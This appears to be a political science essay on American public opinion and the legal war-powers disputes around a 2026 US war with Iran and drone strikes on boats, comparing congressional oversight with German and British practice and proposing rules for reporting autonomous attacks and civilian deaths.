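Neither American deaths nor petrol prices can have caused most of the early opposition to the war. Support was already low in the earliest polls, which ended in its first days, when at most seven Americans had died and drivers were not yet paying much more for petrol.

Party loyalty accounts for much of it. In mid-April, 89% of Democrats and 66% of independents opposed the war, compared with 20% of Republicans. In the Chicago Council's survey, 91% of Democrats said the war was not worth its costs, while 63% of Republicans said it was. This gap of more than 50 points compares with a maximum of 32 points on the same question about Iraq in the three surveys from 2012 to 2020. Early support for the war was also close to Trump's approval rating, as one would expect if many people judged the war by their opinion of the president. The experiments named no president,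 which may be one reason their hypothetical attacks were so much more popular.

Partisanship alone doesn't explain why independents opposed the war by about two to one, or why Republicans were divided. Among Republicans, 77% of those who support Trump's MAGA movement thought the war had been worth fighting, compared with 41% of the rest.

The government also did little to make its case before the first strikes. In the first days of the war, only 27% of Americans thought the United States had tried hard enough at diplomacy, while 39% thought it had not and the rest were unsure. A week later, 62% said the administration had not clearly explained its reasons, and 59% said Iran had not been an imminent military threat. By contrast, Walsh and Schulzke note that more than 70% of Americans favoured the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which followed months of public argument. However, opponents of a war are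 more likely to say that its reasons are unclear. In the later Iran poll, 35% found the explanation clear and 40% supported the war, so some people may have judged the explanation by whether they supported the war.

In the first two days of the Iran war, 56% of Americans thought a long-term conflict was likely, and by the second week 71% expected it to last for months or more. In mid-March, two thirds wanted the United States to end its involvement quickly even if it did not achieve all its goals. YouGov's *Half of Americans expect the Iran war to continue* (2026) reports that by September half of Americans thought the war would last at least another year. These results fit the theory that the public gives up on wars it doesn't expect to win, and could explain part of the fall in support after March.

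Higher prices probably also explain part of the fall in support for the war. In May, 79% of Americans, including 70% of Republicans, said the war had affected the cost of living at least somewhat, according to the Institute for Global Affairs' *How Americans View the Iran War*. But much of the drop in support came before petrol prices peaked in May, so higher prices may have done more to keep support low than to reduce it.

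Deaths could also have had some effect. Ramsay and Gallagher report that Trump's approval, which had been flat for months, began falling again in late July after both sides stepped up their attacks and several Americans died. Gartner and Segura's work on recent deaths would predict this, although approval could also have fallen because renewed fighting made people less hopeful about a settlement.

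It is harder to tell how much Iranian deaths affected American support for the war. The Institute for Global Affairs found that 55% of Americans, including 82% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans, thought it morally unacceptable to strike electricity, fuel or water systems used mostly by civilians. Half of Republicans thought such strikes acceptable. Walsh and Schulzke's conjoint experiment had found a similar pattern, with risk to civilians reducing support for an attack more than twice as much among Democrats as among Republicans. Concern for civilians in Iran would therefore have been strongest among people who already opposed the war, which limits how many minds it could have changed.

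### What one war can show

The Iran war shows that keeping a country's soldiers safe is not enough to make a war popular. Safety may still have raised support, but this is hard to establish because nobody can observe the same war with 2,000 American dead. An AP-NORC poll in March gives some idea of how the public might have viewed such a war. It found that 33% of Americans favoured air strikes on military targets in Iran and 39% opposed them, while only 12% favoured sending ground troops to fight there and 62% opposed it. The question about troops came last, after several milder options, which may have exaggerated the difference. Even so, air strikes faced much less opposition than ground troops, and Trump said that he would not commit ground forces.

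Avoiding casualties may therefore have helped the government in a way that the level of support for the war does not show. A war that a third of the public supports and few people feel strongly about can be easier to continue than one with more supporters and thousands of bereaved families. Polls do not measure this well, because most ask whether people support a war, not what they would do to stop it. One exception is a poll by the Institute for Global Affairs, in which 56% of Americans said the war affected their choice of candidates at least somewhat.

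The war also provides little evidence about automated fighting, because the United States relied mainly on crewed aircraft and missiles. A war fought with autonomous weapons might be less popular than this one if the public dislikes such weapons as much as the surveys suggest, or more popular if it ended sooner.

People who oppose a war may also still disagree about how to end it. In late September most Americans disapproved of how Trump was handling Iran, but YouGov's *Deal or annihilation?* (2026) found no consensus on a way out. The Chicago Council's survey shows why a deal was difficult. Majorities would have let Iran sell its oil freely, but 74% would not accept Iran keeping its enriched uranium, 68% its control of the Strait of Hormuz, and 80% further development of its ballistic missiles. Many people who thought the war was not worth fighting therefore also rejected terms that Iran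 wanted.

By November, more people agreed that Congress should end the war. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken just after the midterm elections, 71% of Americans, including 51% of Republicans, said they would support Congress passing legislation to do so, according to DeCamp's *Poll* (2026).

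## Legislatures, elections and the law when few soldiers are at risk

By 23 June 2026 both chambers of Congress had approved a resolution telling the president to stop the Iran war, but on 26 June the United States bombed Iran again. By November most Americans wanted Congress to pass a law ending the war. The chambers had acted under the War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed in 1973 over President Nixon's veto to keep presidents from fighting long wars without its consent. That law has rarely forced a president to stop military action, and drones have given presidents a new reason to argue that it does not apply.

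### The 60-day clock

The US Constitution lets only Congress declare war but makes the president commander-in-chief. Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration’s Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution*, an essay by a former State Department lawyer, explains how the War Powers Resolution applies to presidents who start fighting on their own. A president who, without approval from Congress, sends forces into "hostilities" or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent must report this within 48 hours. The report starts a 60-day clock. If Congress has not authorised the fighting by the end of the 60 days, the president must stop, though the law allows up to 30 more days if the troops need the time to leave safely. Sending combat-equipped troops to a country where they are not fighting also requires a report, but that report does not start the clock.

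The deadline applies only if an operation counts as hostilities, a word Congress did not define. If it does, the president needs a majority in both chambers to continue past the deadline. If it doesn't, opponents have to pass a bill to stop the operation, and the president can veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so 34 senators or 146 representatives can keep the operation going.

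### Strikes that put no Americans in danger

In 1975 the State Department's legal adviser told Congress that the executive branch took "hostilities" to mean American units "actively engaged in exchanges of fire with opposing units of hostile forces". This definition requires both sides to be shooting. That requirement mattered less when every bomber carried a crew that the enemy might shoot down, but a drone can kill people for months without any exchange of fire.

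President Obama's administration took the argument further in 2011, during NATO's air campaign in Libya. As the 60 days ran out, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose advice normally binds the executive branch, did not accept that the operation fell outside the law. Obama sided with other lawyers, who gave four reasons why it did. The mission was limited, because American forces were supporting allies under a UN resolution. Few Americans were exposed to harm, since there were no ground troops. For the same reason, the fighting was unlikely to escalate. The United States was also using limited means, mainly attacks on air defences and Predator drone strikes on particular targets. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee rejected this argument and approved bipartisan wording that counted the drone strikes as hostilities. But Congress never forced a withdrawal, and the campaign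 lasted until October.

In 2025 President Trump's administration relied on only one of those reasons. On 2 September it began killing people in boats that it said were carrying drugs, first in the Caribbean and later in the Pacific. It reported the first strike to Congress two days later, so the law's 60-day limit expired on 3 November, after 15 strikes had killed about 65 people. That day a senior official said the law did not apply, and the strikes continued. Roll Call's *WH* quotes the official saying that even the broadest reading covered only "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way". Drones had carried out most of the strikes, launched from ships too far away for anyone on the boats to threaten.

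The argument for the boat strikes would exempt many more military operations than the one Obama's lawyers made about Libya, which also relied on the mission being limited and the risk of escalation being low. If danger to Americans is the only test, a president could bomb a country for years without asking Congress, as long as that country could not hit back.

### The drafting history and the executive's reply

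Critics point first to the House committee that drafted the law, which wrote that it had replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because the second term was somewhat broader. The committee meant to include "a state of confrontation in which no shots have been fired" if there was a clear danger of conflict. Congress was also fighting Nixon over the bombing of Cambodia at the time, so it is hard to believe that it intended to leave out air strikes. The Trump administration said that the United States was in an armed conflict with the drug traffickers, so it is odd to deny that the strikes met the lower threshold of hostilities.

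Past practice also favours the critics, though less strongly than they suggest. Presidents of both parties sent Congress reports on missile and air strikes that put few or no Americans at risk, in Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998, Yemen in 2016 and Syria in 2017 and 2018. But presidents usually describe such reports as "consistent with" the War Powers Resolution without saying which clause applies, so they concede little by sending them. Each of those attacks also ended long before the Resolution's 60-day limit, so reporting it did not constrain the president. The Quaker lobby FCNL adds that Congress has used the word "hostilities" broadly since 1973. In a 2019 resolution on Yemen, Congress treated refuelling Saudi-led aircraft as hostilities, and in a 2020 resolution on Iran it did the same for the drone strike that killed General Soleimani. Trump vetoed both resolutions.

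The executive's best reply rests on other provisions of the law, which refer to "introducing" American forces into hostilities and later removing them, and which allow 30 extra days to protect troops as they withdraw. Those provisions make more sense for soldiers in danger than for a drone over the sea. Congress has also known about the 1975 definition for half a century without enacting its own. In 2011 Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, argued that Congress had deliberately left "hostilities" vague so that it and the president could work out the meaning case by case.

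The White House also cited a 1984 Justice Department opinion that the law does not limit the president's authority to deploy forces. By that argument, presidents would be free of the law even if thousands of Americans were dying, so it does not depend on drones. Koh's argument is more serious, but he treats the law as if it protected only soldiers. Congress in 1973 also wanted a say in whether the country went to war, and a drone strike can start a war as easily as a crewed one.

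US courts have mostly declined to decide whether presidents have broken the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit on hostilities without congressional approval. NATO's 1999 bombing campaign over Kosovo lasted 78 days, and members of Congress sued President Clinton for exceeding the limit. An appeals court dismissed the case because Congress had other ways to stop him. Since judges rarely rule on the question, presidents can usually act on their own interpretation of the law.

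### Expected deaths and the power to start a war

The risk to soldiers affects whether US government lawyers think a president may start fighting without Congress. The Office of Legal Counsel asks whether an operation would be "war in the constitutional sense", judging by its nature, scope and duration. Its lawyers consider the risk of casualties, the chance of escalation and whether ground troops will take part.

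Just Security's *The Trump Administration’s Theory of Constitutional War Powers* examines how the office applied this test to the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. The plan involved ground troops and more than 150 aircraft, and the office expected as many as 75 anti-aircraft sites along the route. It still advised that Trump could decide this was not a war. It reasoned that even losing the entire force would probably not amount to the sustained casualties of a constitutional war, citing the 40,934 American casualties in Vietnam as a comparison. The essay calls the comparison odd because the enormous losses in Vietnam drove Congress to pass the War Powers Resolution.

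By that standard, almost no war fought with machines would need approval. The Congressional Research Service counted 18 American deaths in the Iran war, about one for every 2,300 in the Vietnam figure. Foreign deaths matter only indirectly, for instance if they make retaliation more likely. Replacing an air force's crews with drones could therefore strengthen the legal case for not asking Congress, even if the same bombs fell on the same city.

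### The clock and the Iran war

The administration could not say that nobody was at risk in Iran, because Iranian attacks were killing Americans, so it used a different argument to avoid the 60-day deadline. Trump had notified Congress on 2 March, so the 60 days ended on 1 May. That day he wrote to Congress that hostilities had "terminated", because the two sides had not exchanged fire since the ceasefire of 7 April. CBS News' *House vote on Iran war powers resolution fails for third time* reports that the administration also argued that the ceasefire had paused the 60-day count.

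The letter used the 1975 idea that hostilities require an exchange of fire. But the US Navy had been blockading Iranian ports since 13 April, and a blockade closely fits the House committee's description of a confrontation without shots. The administration's two arguments also lead to different day counts. If the clock had only paused, 36 days had passed by the ceasefire, and the bombing of 26 June and 7–23 July would have brought the total to 54. If hostilities had ended, each new round of bombing would start again from zero, and no round in 2026 came close to 60 days. FCNL says critics call this kind of counting "salami slicing".

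Congress was slow to object. By mid-May the House had rejected three resolutions to limit the war, the third on a tied vote, and the Senate had blocked seven. The table shows the main votes after the deadline passed.

| Date in 2026 | Chamber | Votes for and against limiting the war | Republicans in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | House | 212–212 | 3 | Failed on a tie |
| 23 June | Senate | 50–48 | 4 | Passed a measure the House had approved on 3 June |
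| 23 July | House | 214–208 | 4 | Passed |
| 23 July | Senate | 47–49 | 1 | Blocked a separate measure |
| 24 September | Senate | 49–50 | 4 | Failed |

The June measure was a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass without sending it to the president. DeCamp (2026), in *In Historic First, Congress Passes Concurrent War Powers Resolution*, notes that Congress had never before used one to order an end to a war under the 1973 law. Because the resolution bypassed the president's veto, it was also easy to ignore. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot control the executive through measures that are not sent to the president, and most lawyers think this ruling covers war powers too. Gregory Meeks, the Democrat who sponsored the resolution, insisted that it was binding. The White House said it had "no significance", according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution,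 offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026).

The majority was also fragile. Defense One's *Senate joins House in rebuke of Trump over his war in Iran* reports that two Republican senators missed the June vote, one because he was travelling with Trump. If both had voted no, Vice President JD Vance could have broken the resulting tie. By late July the truce had collapsed, more Americans had died and the House had voted against the war again. Zengerle (2026), in *US House votes to curb Trump's Iran war powers*, called the new resolution largely symbolic. DeCamp (2026), in *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution*, notes that the June measure still stood after the Senate refused to pass another in September.

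Few members tried to authorise the war either. Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican who voted with Democrats to end it, had proposed a law that would have let Trump continue only until 30 July. At least a week later, it had one Republican cosponsor. Most members who supported the war preferred not to vote for it, and they did not have to, because the president carried on without their approval. Congress could also have refused to fund the war, but Catalini and Sloan report in *Republicans face a midterm verdict as Iran war drags on* that Republican leaders showed no interest in doing so in August.

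### What the midterm elections showed

On 3 November 2026 voters gave Democrats control of both the House and the Senate. The next afternoon ABC News' *Vance blames Iran war for Republicans' midterms defeat* (2026) reported that Democrats held at least 54 of the Senate's 100 seats, seven more than before, with Alaska and Mississippi too close to call. According to the headline, Vance blamed the war for the result. Trump said he would "do it again".

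Exit polls show that the war mattered to many voters. NBC asked people how the war had affected their vote for Congress and whether attacking Iran had been the right decision (summarised in Thies, 2026, *Exit Poll*).

| Voters who said | Share of all voters | Share of them who voted Democratic |
|---|---|---|
| The war was a crucial or major factor | 74% | 63% |
| The war was a minor factor or no factor | 26% | 28% |
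| Attacking Iran was the right decision | 37% | 7% |
| Attacking Iran was the wrong decision | 63% | 82% |

These figures overstate how many votes the war moved. Someone who had always intended to vote Democratic could truthfully call the war a major factor, and could say the same of several other issues. In ABC's poll, 34% of voters called the war "crucial". It ranks lower still in polls that ask people to pick their main concern. In *Was the Iran War a Top 2026 Midterm Issue?*, published on the conservative site Townhall, Vespa (2026) reports that the cost of living came first. By contrast, *‘It’s the war, stupid’* (2026), on the anti-interventionist site Responsible Statecraft, treats the result as a verdict on Trump's foreign policy.

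Both readings leave out how much the war raised the cost of living. Catalini and Sloan interviewed a restaurant server in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, who had not voted for president in 2024 and now planned to vote for any Democrat. He mentioned that petrol cost nearly a dollar a gallon more than it had a year earlier. A retired salesman in Arizona said that the war had lasted longer than he expected but had not materially affected his life. A pollster would probably record the server's concern as prices, though he blamed the war for them. *Fox News Voter Poll* (Blanton and Balara, 2026) lists the economy, inflation, tariffs and the war together as causes of the Democratic victory, and nobody can neatly separate the war's effect from that of inflation.

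The president's party also usually loses seats in midterm elections, and Trump's approval stood at 38%. To estimate the war's own effect, researchers could compare districts where people drive long distances with similar districts where they don't. Kriner and Shen's comparison of local death rates will not work with about 20 deaths.

Voters did not clearly reward Republicans who had opposed the war. A Democrat won Barrett's seat in Michigan. Senator Susan Collins of Maine, who had been voting since the spring to limit the war, was trailing by six points with 91% of the expected vote counted. If voters punish the whole party, a Republican gains little at the polls by voting against a Republican president's war. Trump cannot run again, so the defeat threatens his successors more than him.

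The election had not ended the blockade by early December. The new Congress, which meets in January 2027, should find it easier to pass a resolution against the war. But overriding a veto would still take 67 senators, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republican votes. Refusing money is a stronger threat, because the president needs Congress to pass a defence budget and a simple majority can refuse.

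### Whose deaths the government counts

Voters and legislators can respond only to deaths they know about. On 21 July the Pentagon's casualty database listed 18 Americans killed and 482 wounded in the Iran war. The next day it listed 14 killed and 420 wounded. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. troops killed recently were moved from the Iran war death toll*, reports that the four removed deaths appeared on 26 July in a new category called "Overseas Operations", along with 207 wounded. Three of the soldiers had died in an attack on a base in Jordan, and one while destroying an Iranian drone in Iraq.

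The Pentagon blamed "temporary data disruptions" and denied hiding the war's toll. The new category starts on 7 July, when the heavy fighting resumed. Moving the deaths suited the claim that hostilities had ended in April, but there is no evidence that this was the reason. The deaths were still public, since the new category listed the soldiers' names and Trump had already said that 18 had died. But someone who checked only the Iran total would have seen no deaths from three weeks of renewed bombing.

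Removing names from a casualty count matters more in a war with few deaths. Removing four from the 4,500 Americans killed in Iraq would have changed the total by less than a tenth of a percent. In July 2026, removing four reduced the total by more than a fifth. Gartner and Segura's research suggests that recent deaths affect opinion most, and the four removed from the count were the most recent. The Pentagon had also held no press briefing on the war since early May, and Central Command had stopped giving reporters casualty updates.

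The US government publishes much less about the foreign civilians it kills. In 2016 Obama ordered the government to publish a yearly count of deaths from strikes outside war zones, and Trump cancelled that requirement in 2019. The law still requires the Pentagon to report civilian casualties to Congress each year, but those reports depend on investigations of the strikes, and Central Command has cut almost all of its civilian-harm team. Outside groups such as HRA and Airwars therefore do much of the counting in Iran, without access to the target files. The boat strikes are even harder to check, because there are few witnesses at sea and the government describes the dead as traffickers.

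### Long conflicts that few voters notice

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023), the political scientist Jon Lindsay argues that automation could make such poorly observed conflicts more common. He reasons that war settles disputes partly by showing how much each side is willing to suffer, and that a state that fights with robots shows it can kill but not whether it would accept losses. Its enemy may then test its resolve by attacking civilians, spreading the war to places without robots or dragging it out. Winning battles while losing few soldiers could therefore lead to longer conflicts in which civilians suffer more.

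Lindsay also argues that AI works best with plentiful data and clear goals, which large, chaotic wars seldom provide. Intelligence work, policing and limited conflicts under settled rules provide more of both, so he expects armies and governments to use AI most in operations short of full-scale war. He warns of "unappreciated human suffering in chronic limited conflicts", though he presents much of this as speculation.

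The Iran war fits parts of the argument. Iran answered a stronger air force by firing on Gulf states and merchant ships, and the war has lasted nine months. But Iran would probably have used its position on the Strait of Hormuz in response to crewed aircraft too, and most of the American attackers had crews. The boat strikes fit better, since the campaign put few Americans in danger and continued past the legal deadline. Ukraine is a counterexample, because both armies use machines on a huge scale and the war is neither limited nor hard to notice.

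Lindsay's scenario would expose the main weakness of the War Powers Resolution, which he does not discuss. Congress designed the resolution's 60-day clock for a war that begins, grows and continues. A campaign of short attacks over several years could kill more people than a two-month war without ever reaching day 60.

### Parliaments that vote on deployments

Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the government must normally obtain the approval of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, before any armed deployment abroad. Under a 2005 law, the government's request must state the mission, the area, the maximum number of soldiers, the expected cost and the duration. The Bundestag can approve or reject the request and can withdraw its approval later. The government must ask again if it wants to continue the deployment after the mandate expires.

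The law applies when German soldiers take part in armed operations or are likely to, whether or not they are in danger. In 2008 the Constitutional Court ruled that the government should have sought parliament's approval before German crews flew radar aircraft over Turkey during the 2003 Iraq war, although those crews fired at nobody. A soldier who steers an armed drone from a base in Germany is involved at least as directly, so the American argument about the boats would probably fail there.

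German law would be harder to apply to autonomous weapons. Soldiers would still launch them, which should be enough to require a vote. But the mandate limits how many soldiers go, and 50 technicians might be able to launch thousands of drones. A Bundestag that wanted to control the scale of an attack would have to limit weapons or targets as well. An automated attack could also be over in minutes, before the Bundestag can vote. In an emergency the government may act first, and in 2015 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that if such an operation ends before a vote is possible, the government only has to report on it afterwards. The government would still have to show that the danger was imminent.

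By custom, British governments since the Iraq war of 2003 have usually let the House of Commons vote before joining a war. In August 2013 it voted 285 to 272 against attacking the Syrian government. It later approved air strikes on the Islamic State group in Iraq but not in Syria. In August 2015, however, a British drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of the group, in Syria. Prime Minister David Cameron told the Commons 17 days later and called the strike self-defence. Britain has also used crewed aircraft without a prior vote, when it bombed Syria in 2018. But a government can easily present an attack as too small or too urgent to debate when it risks no pilots and ends in seconds.

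### Defining hostilities

The most direct way to repair the American law would be to define "hostilities" in it. The National Security Powers Act, a bipartisan bill that Just Security recommends as a model, would count lethal force by or against American forces as hostilities, including force used remotely or intermittently. It would also shorten the time limit to 20 days and cut off funding automatically when the limit expired. The table shows which of the presidents' arguments a definition would answer.

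| Argument | Where presidents have used it | Would a definition answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| No Americans are in danger | Libya, boat strikes | Yes, if it covers remote force |
| The fighting has ended | Iran, 1 May 2026 | Only if it also covers blockades |
| Each attack is a separate event | Several air campaigns | Only if the law adds the days together |
| The law does not bind the president | Boat strikes, Iran resolutions | No |

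Automatic loss of funding would help with the last argument, because officials who spend money without legal authority can face penalties. Congress would also no longer need a two-thirds vote to end a war it had never approved.

A broad definition might require a report and a vote over every exchange of fire with a militia, and Congress could respond by passing permissions so wide that they meant little, as it has done before. The law it passed in 2001 against the perpetrators of the 11 September attacks became the legal basis for years of drone strikes in several countries. A stricter time limit would not have stopped these strikes, because Congress had already authorised them. A definition would work best if every authorisation also had an expiry date, as German mandates do. The bill would need the president's signature or a veto-proof majority, so it is most likely to pass under a president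 who expects the other party to win the next election.

### Telling legislators about autonomous attacks

Legislatures are never told about some attacks. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) notes that American law requires written notice to Congress within 48 hours of certain sensitive operations, such as a raid to kill or capture a particular person. But the law requires only a quarterly briefing on the military's offensive cyber operations, and the briefing need not describe each one.

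A proposal by Malik and colleagues, published in October 2026, covers software that can start a cyberattack without a person's approval. Governments would have to notify an oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising such software for an offensive operation that could affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would name the intended targets, describe the foreseeable side effects and confirm that officials had weighed the expected civilian harm. The committee could also question those officials in private. Malik and colleagues reason that lying consistently through several rounds of testimony is harder than writing a false summary. The committee would then publish a version without the secrets.

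They compared oversight committees in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia, and concluded that at most the American intelligence committees could lawfully receive such a notice today, and only for covert action, not for operations under military command. Australian law bars its committee from reviewing particular operations. The British committee needs the prime minister to agree that an operation is over, and the German one oversees the intelligence services but not the army. They prefer the Canadian approach, in which a minister can delay a review that would do harm but must give reasons and lift the delay when the operation ends.

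The proposal would not cover armed drones or other physical weapons, though a legislature could extend the same duty to them. A more basic limit is that a legislator who learns of an attack may still be unable to judge it or stop it. Trump reported the first boat strike on time, but weeks later the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat on the Senate's armed services committee were still asking for the orders, the legal reasoning and the list of groups the government considered targets.

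Legislators may also receive notice only after a war has begun. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, describe how automated self-defence could in effect let a machine start a conflict, for instance if two countries' autonomous vehicles react to each other and the exchange escalates. A report within 48 or 72 hours would then tell legislators about a conflict that no person had decided to start. Legislators would have more influence over such weapons if they approved in advance the rules for when a machine may fire.

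### Publishing civilian deaths

A law could instead require the government to publish how many civilians its attacks kill. This might reduce public support for attacks, since people in the survey experiments on drones were less willing to support an attack when it was likely to kill civilians. But the government's total may be disputed. In 2016 the Obama administration reported between 64 and 116 non-combatant deaths from 473 strikes outside war zones over seven years, while the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in London had counted at least 380.

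A list of strikes would be more useful than a total. If the Pentagon published the date, place and intended target of each strike, how many people it believed it had killed and how it had classified them, outside investigators could compare the list with hospital records and witness accounts. They could also see when a man counted as a fighter only because software had labelled him one. Some details would have to wait until they no longer endangered an operation, but the government could publish most of them within a year. If it also listed the date, place and cause of each American death, readers could add up the total however the Pentagon categorized the deaths.

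Publication would not stop an attack, and supporters of a war can dismiss the numbers. The investigations would also cost money and need staff that Central Command no longer has. Congress could pay for the staff and make the list a condition of the next defence budget.
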